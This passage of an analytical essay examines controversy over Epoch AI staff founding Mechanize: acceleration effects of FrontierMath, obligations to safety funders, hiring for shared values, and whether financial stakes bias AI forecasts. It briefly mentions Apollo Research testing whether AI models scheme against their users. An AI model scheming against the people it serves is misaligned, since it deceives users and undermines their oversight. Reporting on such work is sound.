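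Epoch has since changed its rules. In June 2025 it promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access, tell all contributors about the funding in advance and name the funders when it releases each one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on unsolved research problems shows the new approach. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, paid for the pilot. Any company can pay to use the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch promises not to give anyone exclusive access.

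These rules deal with fairness and honesty but do little about acceleration. For reinforcement learning, a laboratory needs a program that automatically checks answers to hard problems, and now every laboratory can buy one. In practice, the pilot's 14 unsolved problems are far too few to train on, and they are also extremely hard. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a related benchmark in which five AI systems each had a budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none.

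### Did anyone invest because of a chart?

Epoch's charts have reached far more people than its benchmarks. Sevilla wrote in April 2025 that both "Situational Awareness" and *AI 2027* rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagreed with both. "Situational Awareness" is a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It extends trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AGI is plausible by 2027, and urges the US to get there before China. *AI 2027* uses similar trends to warn that such a race could end in disaster. Aschenbrenner evidently valued Epoch's work, since Epoch's *Funders* page lists a $200,000 gift from him in January 2025 to pilot a new benchmark.

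If a chart convinces investors that AI will keep improving, they may put more money into it, and laboratories can then buy more chips. There is good evidence that investors want Epoch's analysis. In 2025, Sequoia's global equities fund commissioned research on trends in scaling reinforcement learning (RL). Mechanize began selling RL environments the same year. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers clients market forecasts and other help "to guide business decision-making", with answers within 24 hours.

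This argument lacks an example of a decision that Epoch changed. No investor seems to have said publicly that it backed an AI company because of Epoch's data. Even if one had, much of this money would have done little to speed up AI. A fund that buys Nvidia shares from another fund helps laboratories get more chips only indirectly, by making it a little easier for companies to raise money.

Electricity may be a better example. Epoch worked with the Electric Power Research Institute to forecast how much power AI training will need. If utilities use the forecast to build power stations and grid connections in time, data centres will face fewer delays. Better planning could also prevent shortages for everyone else, so it would be odd to hold this against Epoch.

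The laboratories didn't need Epoch's charts. Before Epoch existed, OpenAI had published an analysis of the growth in training compute in 2018 and research in 2020 showing that models improve predictably with scale. From late 2022, investors could also see how many people were using ChatGPT, which was probably more persuasive than Epoch's charts.

Still, the sums are so large that even a tiny influence would matter. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI infrastructure came to about 0.8% of US GDP in early 2026, or roughly $240 billion a year. If Epoch's charts were responsible for a thousandth of that, they added $240 million a year, eight times the generous estimate of $30 million for Mechanize's annual output. Nobody can show that the true share is a thousandth, or even that it is above zero.

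### Skills that left with the staff

The clearest link between Epoch and capabilities work is the people. Building FrontierMath taught Epoch's staff how to write problems that are hard for AI, easy to grade and difficult to cheat on, which is more or less what Mechanize sells. By June 2025 Epoch had also run pilots for benchmarks in remote work and in software engineering, which became Mechanize's speciality. This doesn't show that Mechanize reused any of these benchmarks, but its founders almost certainly brought the experience with them.

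Mechanize's founders also made useful contacts at Epoch. Friedman paid for the FrontierMath pilot and then invested in Mechanize. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all worked with Epoch by the time of the launch, and Mechanize needed labs like these as customers. According to Epoch AI, Besiroglu left with three other employees, so the new company took one Epoch employee besides its three founders.

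This may have made little difference. The founders were talented enough to join an AI company at any time, and might have done so sooner if Epoch hadn't existed, so Epoch may have kept them away from capabilities work for a few years. Mechanize as an independent supplier was estimated to speed up AI by days or weeks, and only part of that would be due to what the founders learned at Epoch.

Other staff have gone in the opposite direction. Marius Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's founders, left to start Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against the people who use them. Anyone who blames Epoch for Mechanize should also give Epoch credit for Apollo.

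### Epoch's defence

Sevilla replies to the critics that people need good evidence about AI, whatever they think of it, and will make better decisions on average if they have that evidence.

Many of the documented uses of Epoch's work are in policy and safety. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has hired Epoch several times. In 2025, Epoch helped METR build a software engineering benchmark. Sentinel Bio, which funds work to prevent pandemics, has given Epoch $165,000 to track AI models in biology, where misuse could be especially dangerous. Stanford's *AI Index*, an annual report that many officials read, gets some of its data from Epoch.

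A list of good uses doesn't show that they outweigh the bad ones, and nobody has a way of adding them up. Sevilla's stronger argument is that without groups like Epoch, a few people close to the technology would know most of what there is to know, while everyone else would have "a limited and delayed view of AI's development". Laboratories already know how much compute they use and how well their unfinished models perform, but civil servants don't, so publishing this information should help civil servants much more.

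That is convincing for Epoch's database and charts. It is weak for FrontierMath, because the public saw only a score while OpenAI had the problems and most of the solutions. One commenter on LessWrong thought the benchmark was still worthwhile because informing the world mattered more than a slight acceleration. Another replied that the information would do little good if Epoch avoided talking about the risks. The benchmark's value depends largely on whether knowing how well models do at research mathematics helped anyone make better decisions, and there is less evidence of that than for Epoch's work on computing power.

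### What can the founders' careers prove?

The founders' new jobs are not evidence about the effects of most of Epoch's work, though the user on X treated them that way. What a laboratory gained from *Chinchilla Scaling* in 2024 depended on what its engineers read and already knew, and nothing the paper's authors did in 2025 could change that. Besiroglu and Hobbhahn both co-wrote Epoch's 2022 paper on compute trends, and it would be absurd to conclude from Besiroglu's career that the paper had accelerated AI and from Hobbhahn's that it had made AI safer.

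The launch shows that at least some of the people choosing projects at Epoch were not worried about acceleration, so they may not have held back results that might help developers. That is a reason to look more carefully at what Epoch published and whom it worked with. The launch also shows that AI companies and their investors valued the skills people used at Epoch. This supports the charge about skills and contacts, but not the claim that research was "directly feeding" into new models.

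FrontierMath is the only known case of Epoch giving something directly to a leading laboratory, and the evidence for it was public three months before Mechanize existed. Judging how much it helped would require knowing which tests OpenAI ran on its unfinished models after o3, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

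## Did the founders break an obligation to funders or colleagues?

Barnett complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that a prominent member of the movement had called him a "sellout and traitor" simply for co-founding an AI startup. One reader replied that the actual accusation was that Barnett had taken money from people who wanted to make AI safer and was now allegedly using the results to do the opposite.

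That would be a betrayal only if Epoch raised its money as a safety organisation and Mechanize benefited from that money or from the work it paid for. People can owe something without signing a contract, but only if they promised it or knowingly let others rely on a false impression.

### Did Epoch present itself as a safety organisation?

In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that the founders had "clearly communicated safety priorities online". His evidence was a comment from three months earlier that began "I personally take AI risks seriously". But the comment was by Sevilla, who didn't join Mechanize. The rest of it also counts against Habryka's claim, because Sevilla went on to say that he had become more sceptical about AI risk over the previous two years and would favour "slightly faster development".

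In the same comment, Sevilla explained that Epoch's managers had chosen not to discuss risks publicly or work on measuring them because they disagreed among themselves, didn't want to alienate people who doubted the risks, and thought the evidence fell below their usual standard. Some people had told him they hoped Epoch would gain influence and then speak out about the dangers, but he said he wasn't comfortable with that strategy. So anyone who read the whole comment in January 2025 knew that Epoch wasn't planning to campaign on safety later.

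Epoch's early years fit Habryka's view better. At its launch in 2022, Epoch AI said it worked "to support AI strategy" and collaborated closely with Open Philanthropy and with an AI governance team at Rethink Priorities. A reader worried that its research might get people excited about building bigger models, and noted that The Economist had featured it under the headline "The blessings of scale". In the same discussion, someone from Epoch recalled at least three times when it had dropped a project or cut information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. This suggests that Epoch cared about the risk of accelerating AI.

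Epoch also asked for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023 and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. One commenter thought readers could reasonably assume some shared values, since the posts carried no disclaimer.

Still, Epoch doesn't seem to have promised anyone that it would slow AI down. Its *2022 impact report*, which it used to raise money, offered to study "which levers can be used to influence AI progress", and such levers could be used to speed AI up or slow it down. One critic who had believed that Epoch existed to reduce the risk of extinction admitted that Epoch had explicitly said otherwise.

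The founders' reputations differed from Epoch's. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three over several years, said in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that they had discussed safety in good faith but never seemed "anti-acceleration or significantly pro-safety". Lin didn't feel betrayed. Ngo, however, found it jarring that people who built tests of AI had used their work on public goods "to go accelerationist". Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders had never belonged to the AI safety community. Ngo accepted that they were a less clear example of this than he had thought, but maintained that they had benefited enough from the community for his criticism to still apply.

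Barnett has the best defence, having publicly argued against slowing AI for at least two and a half years before the launch. Besiroglu's defence is weaker because he was a co-founder and associate director of Epoch and so shares responsibility for how it presented itself to donors and recruits, while Barnett was only an employee.

### Did safety money pay for the start-up?

The public descriptions of the grants are short. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $6.9 million in 2023 for "general support", which normally lets the recipient decide how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy described Epoch's job as studying the pace of AI progress and forecasting its economic effects. Its *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations* records a grant of $188,558. *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, from the foundation Good Ventures, lists another $4.1 million over two years for research on "the trajectory and impact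 of AI".

Open Philanthropy filed all three grants under potential risks from advanced AI, so the money came from a safety programme. But none of the grant descriptions mentions slowing AI down or limits what Epoch's staff could do afterwards. The full agreements may include such conditions, but Barnett wrote that, as far as he knew, the grant that supported him did not.

Sevilla's account of what the funder wanted is more informative, although it comes from the recipient. He thought Open Philanthropy paid Epoch mainly to gather evidence for the models of AI progress that Open Philanthropy's staff were building. Two senior people at Open Philanthropy had praised the paper on algorithmic progress for that reason. He also said that Epoch had complete editorial control and had turned down topics the funder's staff suggested.

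Barnett denied that anyone had diverted donations to Mechanize. He described it as a new company with its own funding and no financial or operational overlap with his earlier work. The reader who had accused him then corrected the part of the accusation that described the funders as people who wanted to slow AI down.

In a similar exchange later, another forum user accused the founders of "basically taking openphil money to develop a startup idea". When asked for a source, the user withdrew any suggestion that Open Philanthropy had knowingly funded Mechanize, but still thought it very likely that its grants had supported early work on the company through the founders' salaries. The only related work the user could find from the founders' time at Epoch was research on the theory of job automation.

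This narrower claim is probably true to some extent. Erdil and Besiroglu were still on Epoch's staff for a few weeks after the launch, and lining up seven backers takes time. An associate of Marcus Abramovitch, one of the investors, credited him with nudging Erdil to start the company. Abramovitch replied that Erdil "was doing it" anyway, and the associate clarified that the nudge was mainly to persuade the founders that a nonprofit was the wrong structure for their plans. They had apparently been thinking about the project for long enough to consider making it a nonprofit, but nobody has published when work began or said whether they did it in their own time.

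The sums would have been small. If each founder cost Epoch $200,000 a year and all three spent three months doing nothing but preparing Mechanize, the total would be $150,000, or about 1% of the $13.3 million that Open Philanthropy had given Epoch by then. If Epoch hadn't agreed to this, the founders would have misused a charity's money, and Epoch's managers would have had good reason to be angry. But Epoch reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck.

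Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have commented publicly on Mechanize, but it has kept funding Epoch. It gave about $26 million between March and October 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly twice what it had given Epoch in total before April 2025. Open Philanthropy would hardly have done this if it thought Epoch had cheated it, though it may still think badly of the three people who left.

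### Did Mechanize take Epoch's benchmarks?

When Mechanize launched, Habryka wondered whether it would have to pay Epoch to use Epoch's benchmarks. Barnett partly answered this on the forum, writing that Mechanize did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous roles "in any substantial capacity".

One critic found this clarification useful but complained that words like "meaningfully" left a lot of room for interpretation. Barnett replied that nobody had produced any evidence against him, and that people kept treating the accusation as credible after he had denied it. His reply was fair, but the critic was also right that the denial was vague, since Barnett could just as easily have written "we will not use them."

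It is unclear whether Mechanize bought intellectual property from Epoch. A later forum comment cited a tweet that supposedly implied it had, but neither organisation appears to have confirmed a sale. If there was one, Epoch got something in return, and anyone who objected would have to raise it with Epoch's managers.

OpenAI owns the core problems of FrontierMath, so Epoch couldn't have licensed them to Mechanize. Nobody has shown that Mechanize used Epoch's pilot benchmarks for programming and remote work.

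One forum member, who had talked privately to others about the case, thought the founders had gained only things like skills and reputation from Epoch's funders. The member saw the arrangement as a fair trade between people whose values partly overlapped.

A less forgiving commenter imagined a new lawyer who spends several years learning the trade at an environmental group's expense, then goes straight to a highly paid job at a timber company. Most people at the group would call that lawyer a sellout. Barnett had argued that it was absurd to expect permanent loyalty to past donors, but the commenter pointed out that the duty could be temporary. Governments often make officials wait before they take certain jobs, partly because even the appearance of profiting from public service damages trust.

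By that standard, Erdil and Besiroglu did badly, since they launched the company before they left. But the lawyer in the example joined one side of a fight and then switched, while Epoch employed people on both sides and told the public so little about risk that it's hard to say which side the founders were supposed to be on. The commenter would "probably acquit" Barnett, which seems right.

### What does Epoch's director believe?

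Sevilla wrote that he had helped start Epoch to get better evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had grown more sceptical as the evidence came in. He attributed this to how society had reacted to AI, his part in several risk assessments, and AI developing more gradually than he had expected ten years earlier.

During the argument over Mechanize, he set out his position on X. His median date for nearly full automation of society was 2045, with very large benefits by 2030. He saw a 15% chance that AI would turn out bad for humans overall. He wasn't very worried about a violent takeover by AI, but he was worried about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment. He opposed export controls and wanted many people to develop AI, not a small group. He doubted that anyone would robustly solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. On balance, he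 supported faster development so that people could benefit sooner.

Those are his own views, not Epoch's, although he thought its more outspoken staff also leaned towards scepticism. He called his beliefs "brittle" and said favouring faster development made him nervous.

In his most controversial remark, he said he wouldn't accept a hypothetical 100-year delay that cut the risk of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He said he would seriously consider the delay if it cut the risk by a factor of 100. He added that he didn't think the world faced such a choice, and that it wasn't his place to make it alone.

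If only people alive today count, he has a good case. Nearly all 8 billion of them would die during the delay. Suppose AI would otherwise have saved half, or 4 billion. Even if every bad outcome killed everyone, cutting the risk by 14 percentage points would save only 1.1 billion people in expectation. On the same simple assumptions, the delay becomes worthwhile if extinction would also prevent more than about 20 billion future lives, since 14% of the total 28 to 29 billion is 4 billion. That number is tiny by the standards of people who worry about the long-term future, so it's understandable that they were appalled.

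His exception is harder to explain. Cutting a 15% risk by a factor of 100 leaves 0.15%. Someone who rejects a deal that removes 14 percentage points of risk has almost no reason to accept one that removes 14.85, so he was probably expressing an attitude rather than doing a calculation.

### Is it wrong to put your family first?

Sevilla said he "selfishly" wanted himself, his friends and his family to benefit from AI. He wrote that it might matter a great deal to some older relatives whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. One forum user thought this was why he supported Mechanize, and that he was leaving Epoch to join it. Sevilla replied that he was not, and said he had turned down chances to join major AI laboratories because he thought Epoch did more good. He found it frustrating that people expected him to pretend he didn't care most about those closest to him.

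His critics replied that giving equal weight to everyone's welfare is a core value of effective altruism. Others pointed out that hardly any effective altruists actually do so, and that many people who want to slow AI down are trying to protect their own children.

A more careful objection was that Sevilla should be impartial at work, because people who work on AI may be imposing risks on strangers. We expect politicians to love their mothers, the argument went, but we also expect them not to give their mothers' interests extra weight when voting on a law. A defender answered that nothing Epoch did could help Sevilla's relatives without helping everyone else like them, and that a politician who wants "a better world for my children" isn't corrupt.

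But the interests of "everyone else like them" can differ from other people's. People over about 50 might sensibly accept more risk to get new medicine soon, whereas a parent of small children might prefer to wait. A person who gives extra weight to elderly relatives will therefore lean towards speed, even without planning to favour those relatives personally.

This could have biased Sevilla's judgement, but he disclosed it himself and it isn't a conflict of interest in the usual sense. One defender noted that nobody would have complained about him loving his family if he had wanted to slow AI down. Someone who cared equally about everyone alive and not much about future generations could reach the same conclusion as Sevilla, so most of the disagreement is about future people and the size of the risk.

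### Should Epoch have returned unspent grants?

In February 2023 Epoch AI was trying to raise $6.07 million to cover the two years to September 2025. Sevilla gradually became more sceptical over much the same period. Funders may therefore have supported Epoch because of views that had changed by the time it spent their money.

A forum commenter suggested asking whether a donor would have funded Epoch for so long had they known how its views would change. If not, the commenter thought Epoch might have an ethical duty to return the remaining money or pass it on to another charity. They compared Epoch to a progressive campaign group that becomes moderate halfway through a grant, and said such a group shouldn't use progressives' money to promote its new position.

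The same person acknowledged a weakness in the comparison: donors to a campaign group fund its position, while Epoch's donors funded forecasts and data, which they received. Another commenter asked how far such a rule would extend, and whether 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, should refund its donors because it decided to concentrate on AI.

Epoch budgeted $3.42 million for the year to September 2025, and Mechanize launched with about five and a half months of that year left. If spending had gone to plan, around $1.6 million of the budget was still unspent and therefore at stake.

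Epoch probably didn't owe Open Philanthropy notice of the change. Sevilla had published his views in January 2025, and the foundation gave Epoch another $8.5 million that April, so it seems to have been content with what it was funding. Smaller donors from 2023 had less chance to notice the change, since they weren't in regular contact with Epoch and may not have read Sevilla's forum comments. Epoch could have written to them at almost no cost, and anyone who objected could have asked for their share back.

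The problem will come up again. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and many charities lost promised grants, effective altruists argued for giving organisations several years of money at once. This protects organisations from a funder's sudden changes of mind, but it also gives them more time to change their own views while still spending the funder's money.

### Should forecasting groups hire for shared values?

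*Chris Leong's Quick takes* is a series of short forum posts that began in 2019. In a post the day after Mechanize launched, Leong (2019) argued that forecasting groups should be more careful about whom they hire. One such departure could be bad luck, but three people had left the same organisation. Leong thought that forecasters need colleagues with different views to correct their biases, and outsiders who can share information with them freely. Both become harder if sceptics might use what they learn to "cash in on the AI boom". Leong called this "a massive burning of the commons".

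The best argument that the three founders wronged their colleagues is that the next sceptic who applies for a job at a safety-funded group may face more suspicion because of what the founders did. It is the best argument because it doesn't depend on their having broken a promise or misspent money. Ryan Greenblatt, who thought Leong had misrepresented Barnett's motives, also gave some weight to cooperation. He was sympathetic to the view that Mechanize was unlikely to be the best altruistic choice even for someone with the founders' beliefs.

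However, nobody has identified any confidential information that the founders misused. It would also be odd to blame them for all of the lost trust, since other people choose whether to distrust the next sceptic.

A hiring filter would have kept out Barnett and Erdil, and Epoch would have lost their long public argument about timelines, one of the more useful things it produced. One forum user asked how a group can forecast AGI well if it hires only people who are already committed to an early date. A filter also wouldn't have stopped Besiroglu, who was there from the start and could have been the one applying it.

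Leong would have been happy to hire someone honest, wise and responsible whose views were the opposite of his own, and he agreed that "value alignment" was a simplification. One commenter suggested looking at motives rather than views, such as a strong attraction to money or a lack of self-awareness. These are surely more relevant than someone's estimate of the risk from AI, but they are also much harder to judge in an interview.

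Others thought the lesson was for funders, who should look at an organisation as a whole and not just at its proposal. This advice is easier to follow and doesn't require anyone to hide an opinion. But Open Philanthropy had probably already done this. One of its staff had advised Epoch since 2022, and its senior people read Epoch's papers. The people most surprised were onlookers who had assumed that a group with safety funding must share the funder's fears.

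Leong also expected Epoch to find it harder to raise money, but the 2026 grants show that it didn't. In February 2026 Leong called for a competitor that people could trust with sensitive findings about AI's progress, though he still described Epoch as his go-to source in many cases. Josh You of Epoch replied with a list of organisations that already did similar work, including METR, and said he would welcome more.

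Punishing people for their views also discourages others from stating theirs, and none of these proposals avoids that problem. One of Epoch's harshest critics felt bad about singling out Sevilla, because he had been unusually open about what he believed. The critic guessed that for every organisation like Epoch, at least three others only pretended to care about the risk of extinction. If that is even roughly right, those organisations will learn from the attacks on Sevilla to keep quiet, and funders will know less about the people they pay. A funder that wants to prevent another Mechanize could instead write a conflict-of-interest rule into its grants, requiring staff to tell their employer before they start raising money for a company. The rule would apply equally to optimists and pessimists, and everyone would know what staff had agreed to.

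## Do forecasters with a financial stake in AI forecast differently?

Mechanize gave its founders a financial interest in a subject that Epoch had paid them to study, which makes their forecasts since April 2025 harder to take at face value. The same is true of several other people whose AI predictions have reached a wide audience.

### Who else has gone from forecasting AI to profiting from it?

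Leopold Aschenbrenner is the most famous example. In his 2024 essays, "Situational Awareness", he argued that AGI was plausible by 2027. By October 2025 he was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, according to a Fortune profile (Goldman, 2025). The fund grew to $45 billion by betting on memory chip and data centre companies, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). The fund also held a large stake in Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner's fiancée was chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

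Several people behind OpenAI's early measurements of AI progress also went to Anthropic. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote the 2018 analysis of training compute. Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic, and Hernandez later worked there. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws had ten authors, including Amodei and three of his future co-founders, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Unlike Mechanize's founders, most of these people already worked for an AI company when they published their results, but they were still right that models would keep improving with scale.

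In 2025 Anthropic also hired two people who had worked on AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, had written at length about the chance of transformative AI this century. He left in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on the computing power of the human brain is a standard source for AI timelines, joined the company directly from Open Philanthropy later that year.

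Other forecasters have chosen to stay independent of AI companies. Sevilla said he had turned down chances to join major laboratories. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. He went on to lead *AI 2027*, whose forecast dates are about as early as any AI company's, so people can make early forecasts without a financial motive.

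Founders, employees and investors also have different things at stake. A founder's wealth is usually tied up in one company, which has to persuade investors, customers and recruits that its plan will work. Employees may own shares but rarely have to raise money, and they are more likely to have a boss who reads their forecasts. An investor in listed companies can sell quickly or bet on prices falling, so they can profit from pessimistic forecasts as well as optimistic ones.

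A list of famous cases can't show how often forecasters make this move, because it leaves out those who didn't. Epoch's seven founders are at least a complete group. Besiroglu started Mechanize, Heim went to RAND, Hobbhahn started Apollo Research, and Sevilla and Ho stayed at Epoch. Besiroglu is the only known case among the seven, but seven people from one organisation are far too few to estimate a rate.

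### How could a stake change a forecast?

The crudest possibility is hype, meaning that people exaggerate how soon AI will be powerful so that others will give them money. Aschenbrenner's latest forecasts are open to this suspicion. In a November 2026 letter, he told his investors to expect full-on superintelligence in 2028 and reported a 65% loss in the third quarter, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). He also predicted that the leading laboratories' combined revenue would pass $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, according to the Chinese news report *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026). His largest private investment is Anthropic, which would collect a good part of that revenue.

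But he had predicted AGI by 2027 before he had a fund, and by the time of the letter the fund wasn't accepting new money. Some of his claims are also close to independent estimates. He expects about three years' worth of progress in 2027, measured at the 2024 rate, and METR had already estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

The fund's losses aren't good evidence against his forecasts either. It had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. A fund that borrows three dollars for each of its own holds four dollars' worth of shares, so a 17% fall in their price destroys about two-thirds of its capital. Aschenbrenner's fund lost that much in July because he had borrowed too much, and nobody yet knows whether he is right about 2028.

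Founders may also mislead themselves. People who have worked on a plan for a year know every step in detail and tend to think less about how often similar plans have failed. A founder who sincerely expects simulated offices to produce reliable AI workers could be overconfident for this reason.

A stake can also affect what people publish. If a company's researchers run ten analyses and release only the three that make its market look large, readers will get a distorted picture even if every number is correct. Secrecy makes this worse. Mechanize's founders have seen how the best models fail at realistic tasks, which is valuable evidence about timelines, but their confidentiality agreements don't even let them name their customers.

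Self-selection is hard to distinguish from bias, because people who already expect powerful AI soon may be more likely to join AI companies. Suppose 50 of 100 forecasters expect powerful AI within ten years and the other 50 expect it later. If five of the first group and one of the second join AI companies, six people have a stake. Five of those six (83%) expect powerful AI soon, compared with 45 of the remaining 94 (48%), a gap that looks like bias even though nobody has changed a forecast.

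There were signs of self-selection before AI was a big business. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass people within 30 years of reaching human level. The median answer was 90% among people who attended conferences on AGI and 50% among the most cited AI researchers. The conference attendees presumably took the idea seriously already.

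Some financial interests favour predicting later dates. Good Judgment sells the predictions of *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, and could lose business if AI replaced them. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes a published summary of when superforecasters expect AI to beat them. The company may well be right, but it has a financial interest in the answer. Nonprofits that warn about AI have the opposite incentive, since donors are more likely to give if the danger seems close.

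### What happened when banks rated their own clients?

Finance is a cleaner test, because advice can be checked against later share prices. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter organises the sale for a fee. The bank's analysts then advise investors on whether to buy the shares. They have a reason to recommend them, since the bank wants more business from the company.

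Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) compared how underwriters' analysts and analysts at other firms rated American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the first month when the rules allowed underwriters to comment, their analysts made about 50% more "buy" recommendations than the others did. The shares they recommended then performed worse than those the other analysts recommended.

The performance of the shares matters because underwriters examine a company closely before they sell its shares. If better information had made their analysts enthusiastic, their recommendations should have done better than other people's. People who work at AI laboratories also know things that outsiders don't, so the best way to judge their forecasts is to see whether they come true.

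A year earlier, Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols had found that underwriters' analysts gave more favourable recommendations and higher forecasts of long-term growth than other analysts, but their earnings forecasts weren't generally higher. Everyone can soon check an earnings forecast against the company's reported earnings, while a long-term growth forecast takes years to check. If AI forecasters behave the same way, a financial stake should distort their claims about the 2040s more than their predictions of next year's AI test scores.

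The comparison has limits. Bank analysts cover companies as part of their job, whereas Mechanize's founders started a company because they believed in its plan. Part of the gap in finance may also arise because companies can choose banks whose analysts already like them.

### Do people who work in AI expect faster progress?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, is repeatedly surveying a panel of AI experts over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys of 339 people. There were no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and any gaps were small and rarely statistically significant.

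This is decent evidence that working in the industry doesn't make people much more optimistic. But of the 76 industry experts who completed all three surveys, only 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The researchers also grouped people by profession rather than by what they owned, so some academics may hold more Nvidia shares than some industry engineers.

Another survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), covered the economy as well. From October 2025 to February 2026, the researchers asked people to choose between three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. The researchers combined industry staff and policy experts into one group of "AI experts".

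| Group | People | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Chance of rapid progress | Yearly US growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% | 14% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 62% | 16% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% | 13% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 59% | 18% | 4.5% |

The groups largely agreed about how fast AI would improve, and the general public gave the rapid scenario the highest probability. The groups disagreed more about what very capable AI would do for the economy, and the AI experts were the most optimistic. A financial stake could explain the experts' optimism, since people who own part of an AI company want its products to be valuable. But nearly half of the experts were policy researchers, and people who expect AI to transform the economy are more likely to choose to work on it.

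The survey was also too small to rule out a substantial difference. Individual answers about slow progress had a standard deviation of at least 25 percentage points. With 69 economists and only 27 people from industry, the difference between the two groups' average answers would have a standard error of about six points, so the survey would probably miss a real gap of ten points.

Only 121 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted ended up in the final sample. The survey took eight hours on average, and people who spend that long answering questions about AI may not be typical of their profession. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias among the main weaknesses of such surveys, along with the effects of question wording. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had trouble with the wording of a question that asked its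 panel to predict what the panel would say in 2030. FRI revised its report after an error over this, according to a reader's comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The largest gap is between the expert panelists and the heads of the AI companies. The company leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the average panelist gave only a 23% chance to a rapid scenario by 2030. Part of this gap could be hype, because a chief executive's public forecast reaches investors and can help raise money, unlike a survey response. But people who are unusually confident about AI are also more likely to start an AI company or be chosen to lead one.

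The leaders may also have been better informed. In 2025 the median expert on FRI's panel expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the corrected problems in June 2026, about four years ahead of that forecast. Anyone who trusted the experts over the leaders because the experts had less to gain would have been further from the truth on this question. This single result doesn't show that the leaders are right about superhuman AI.

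Expertise in a subject doesn't seem to make people much better or worse at forecasting it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. The study did not compare forecasters with and without a financial stake in AI.

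A better test would follow the same people before and after they acquired a stake. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could eventually do this with its panel, since it has begun repeating its early questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) describes the first such update. If panelists who join AI companies then change their forecasts more than those who don't, that would be much stronger evidence of bias than any comparison between professions. But they would also learn things at their new jobs, so researchers would still need to check whose forecasts came true.

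None of these researchers is entirely free of outside interests either. Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main funder, helped pay for both the expert panel and the economic survey.

### What would a stake in Mechanize predict?

Erdil placed full automation of remote work in 2045, 20 years away, when most people in the field expected a drop-in remote worker within ten years. This doesn't fit the simple theory of hype, which would predict an early date to excite investors. His answer was also rather traditional. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a historical tendency to place AGI roughly 15–25 years in the future.

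His investors don't seem to have minded. Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Patrick Collison backed Mechanize, and Roytburg lists all three among the first investors in Aschenbrenner's fund. So they backed one forecaster who thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and another who expected it around 2045. An investor doesn't have to decide who is right, because both businesses could make money long before 2045.

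A late forecast for superintelligence could even help Mechanize. In their announcement, Barnett and colleagues wrote that the "serious shortcomings" of AI models put most of AI's economic value out of reach, and they offered to supply the training that would fix them. Investors would have little reason to back a supplier if the laboratories could fix everything themselves within two years, but a long list of missing skills suggests many years of orders. Late dates also make the company seem less dangerous, since speeding up office automation is easier to defend if superintelligence is decades away. The founders were not as cautious about the size of the market, which they called "absurdly large".

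A financial motive can explain Aschenbrenner's early dates and Erdil's late ones equally well, so it isn't much use as an explanation. It is more helpful to look at what the founders believed before they had a company.

The founders held their main beliefs before they started Mechanize. Erdil and Besiroglu made their case for explosive growth in 2023, and Barnett had publicly opposed slowing AI for at least two and a half years before the launch. Besiroglu's timeline didn't move earlier between 2023 and 2025, when most other forecasters' did. The Epoch AI podcast in which Barnett and Erdil debated their timelines is weaker evidence, because they recorded it only a month before announcing Mechanize and were probably already planning the company. Overall, self-selection explains the founders' forecasts better than bias does.

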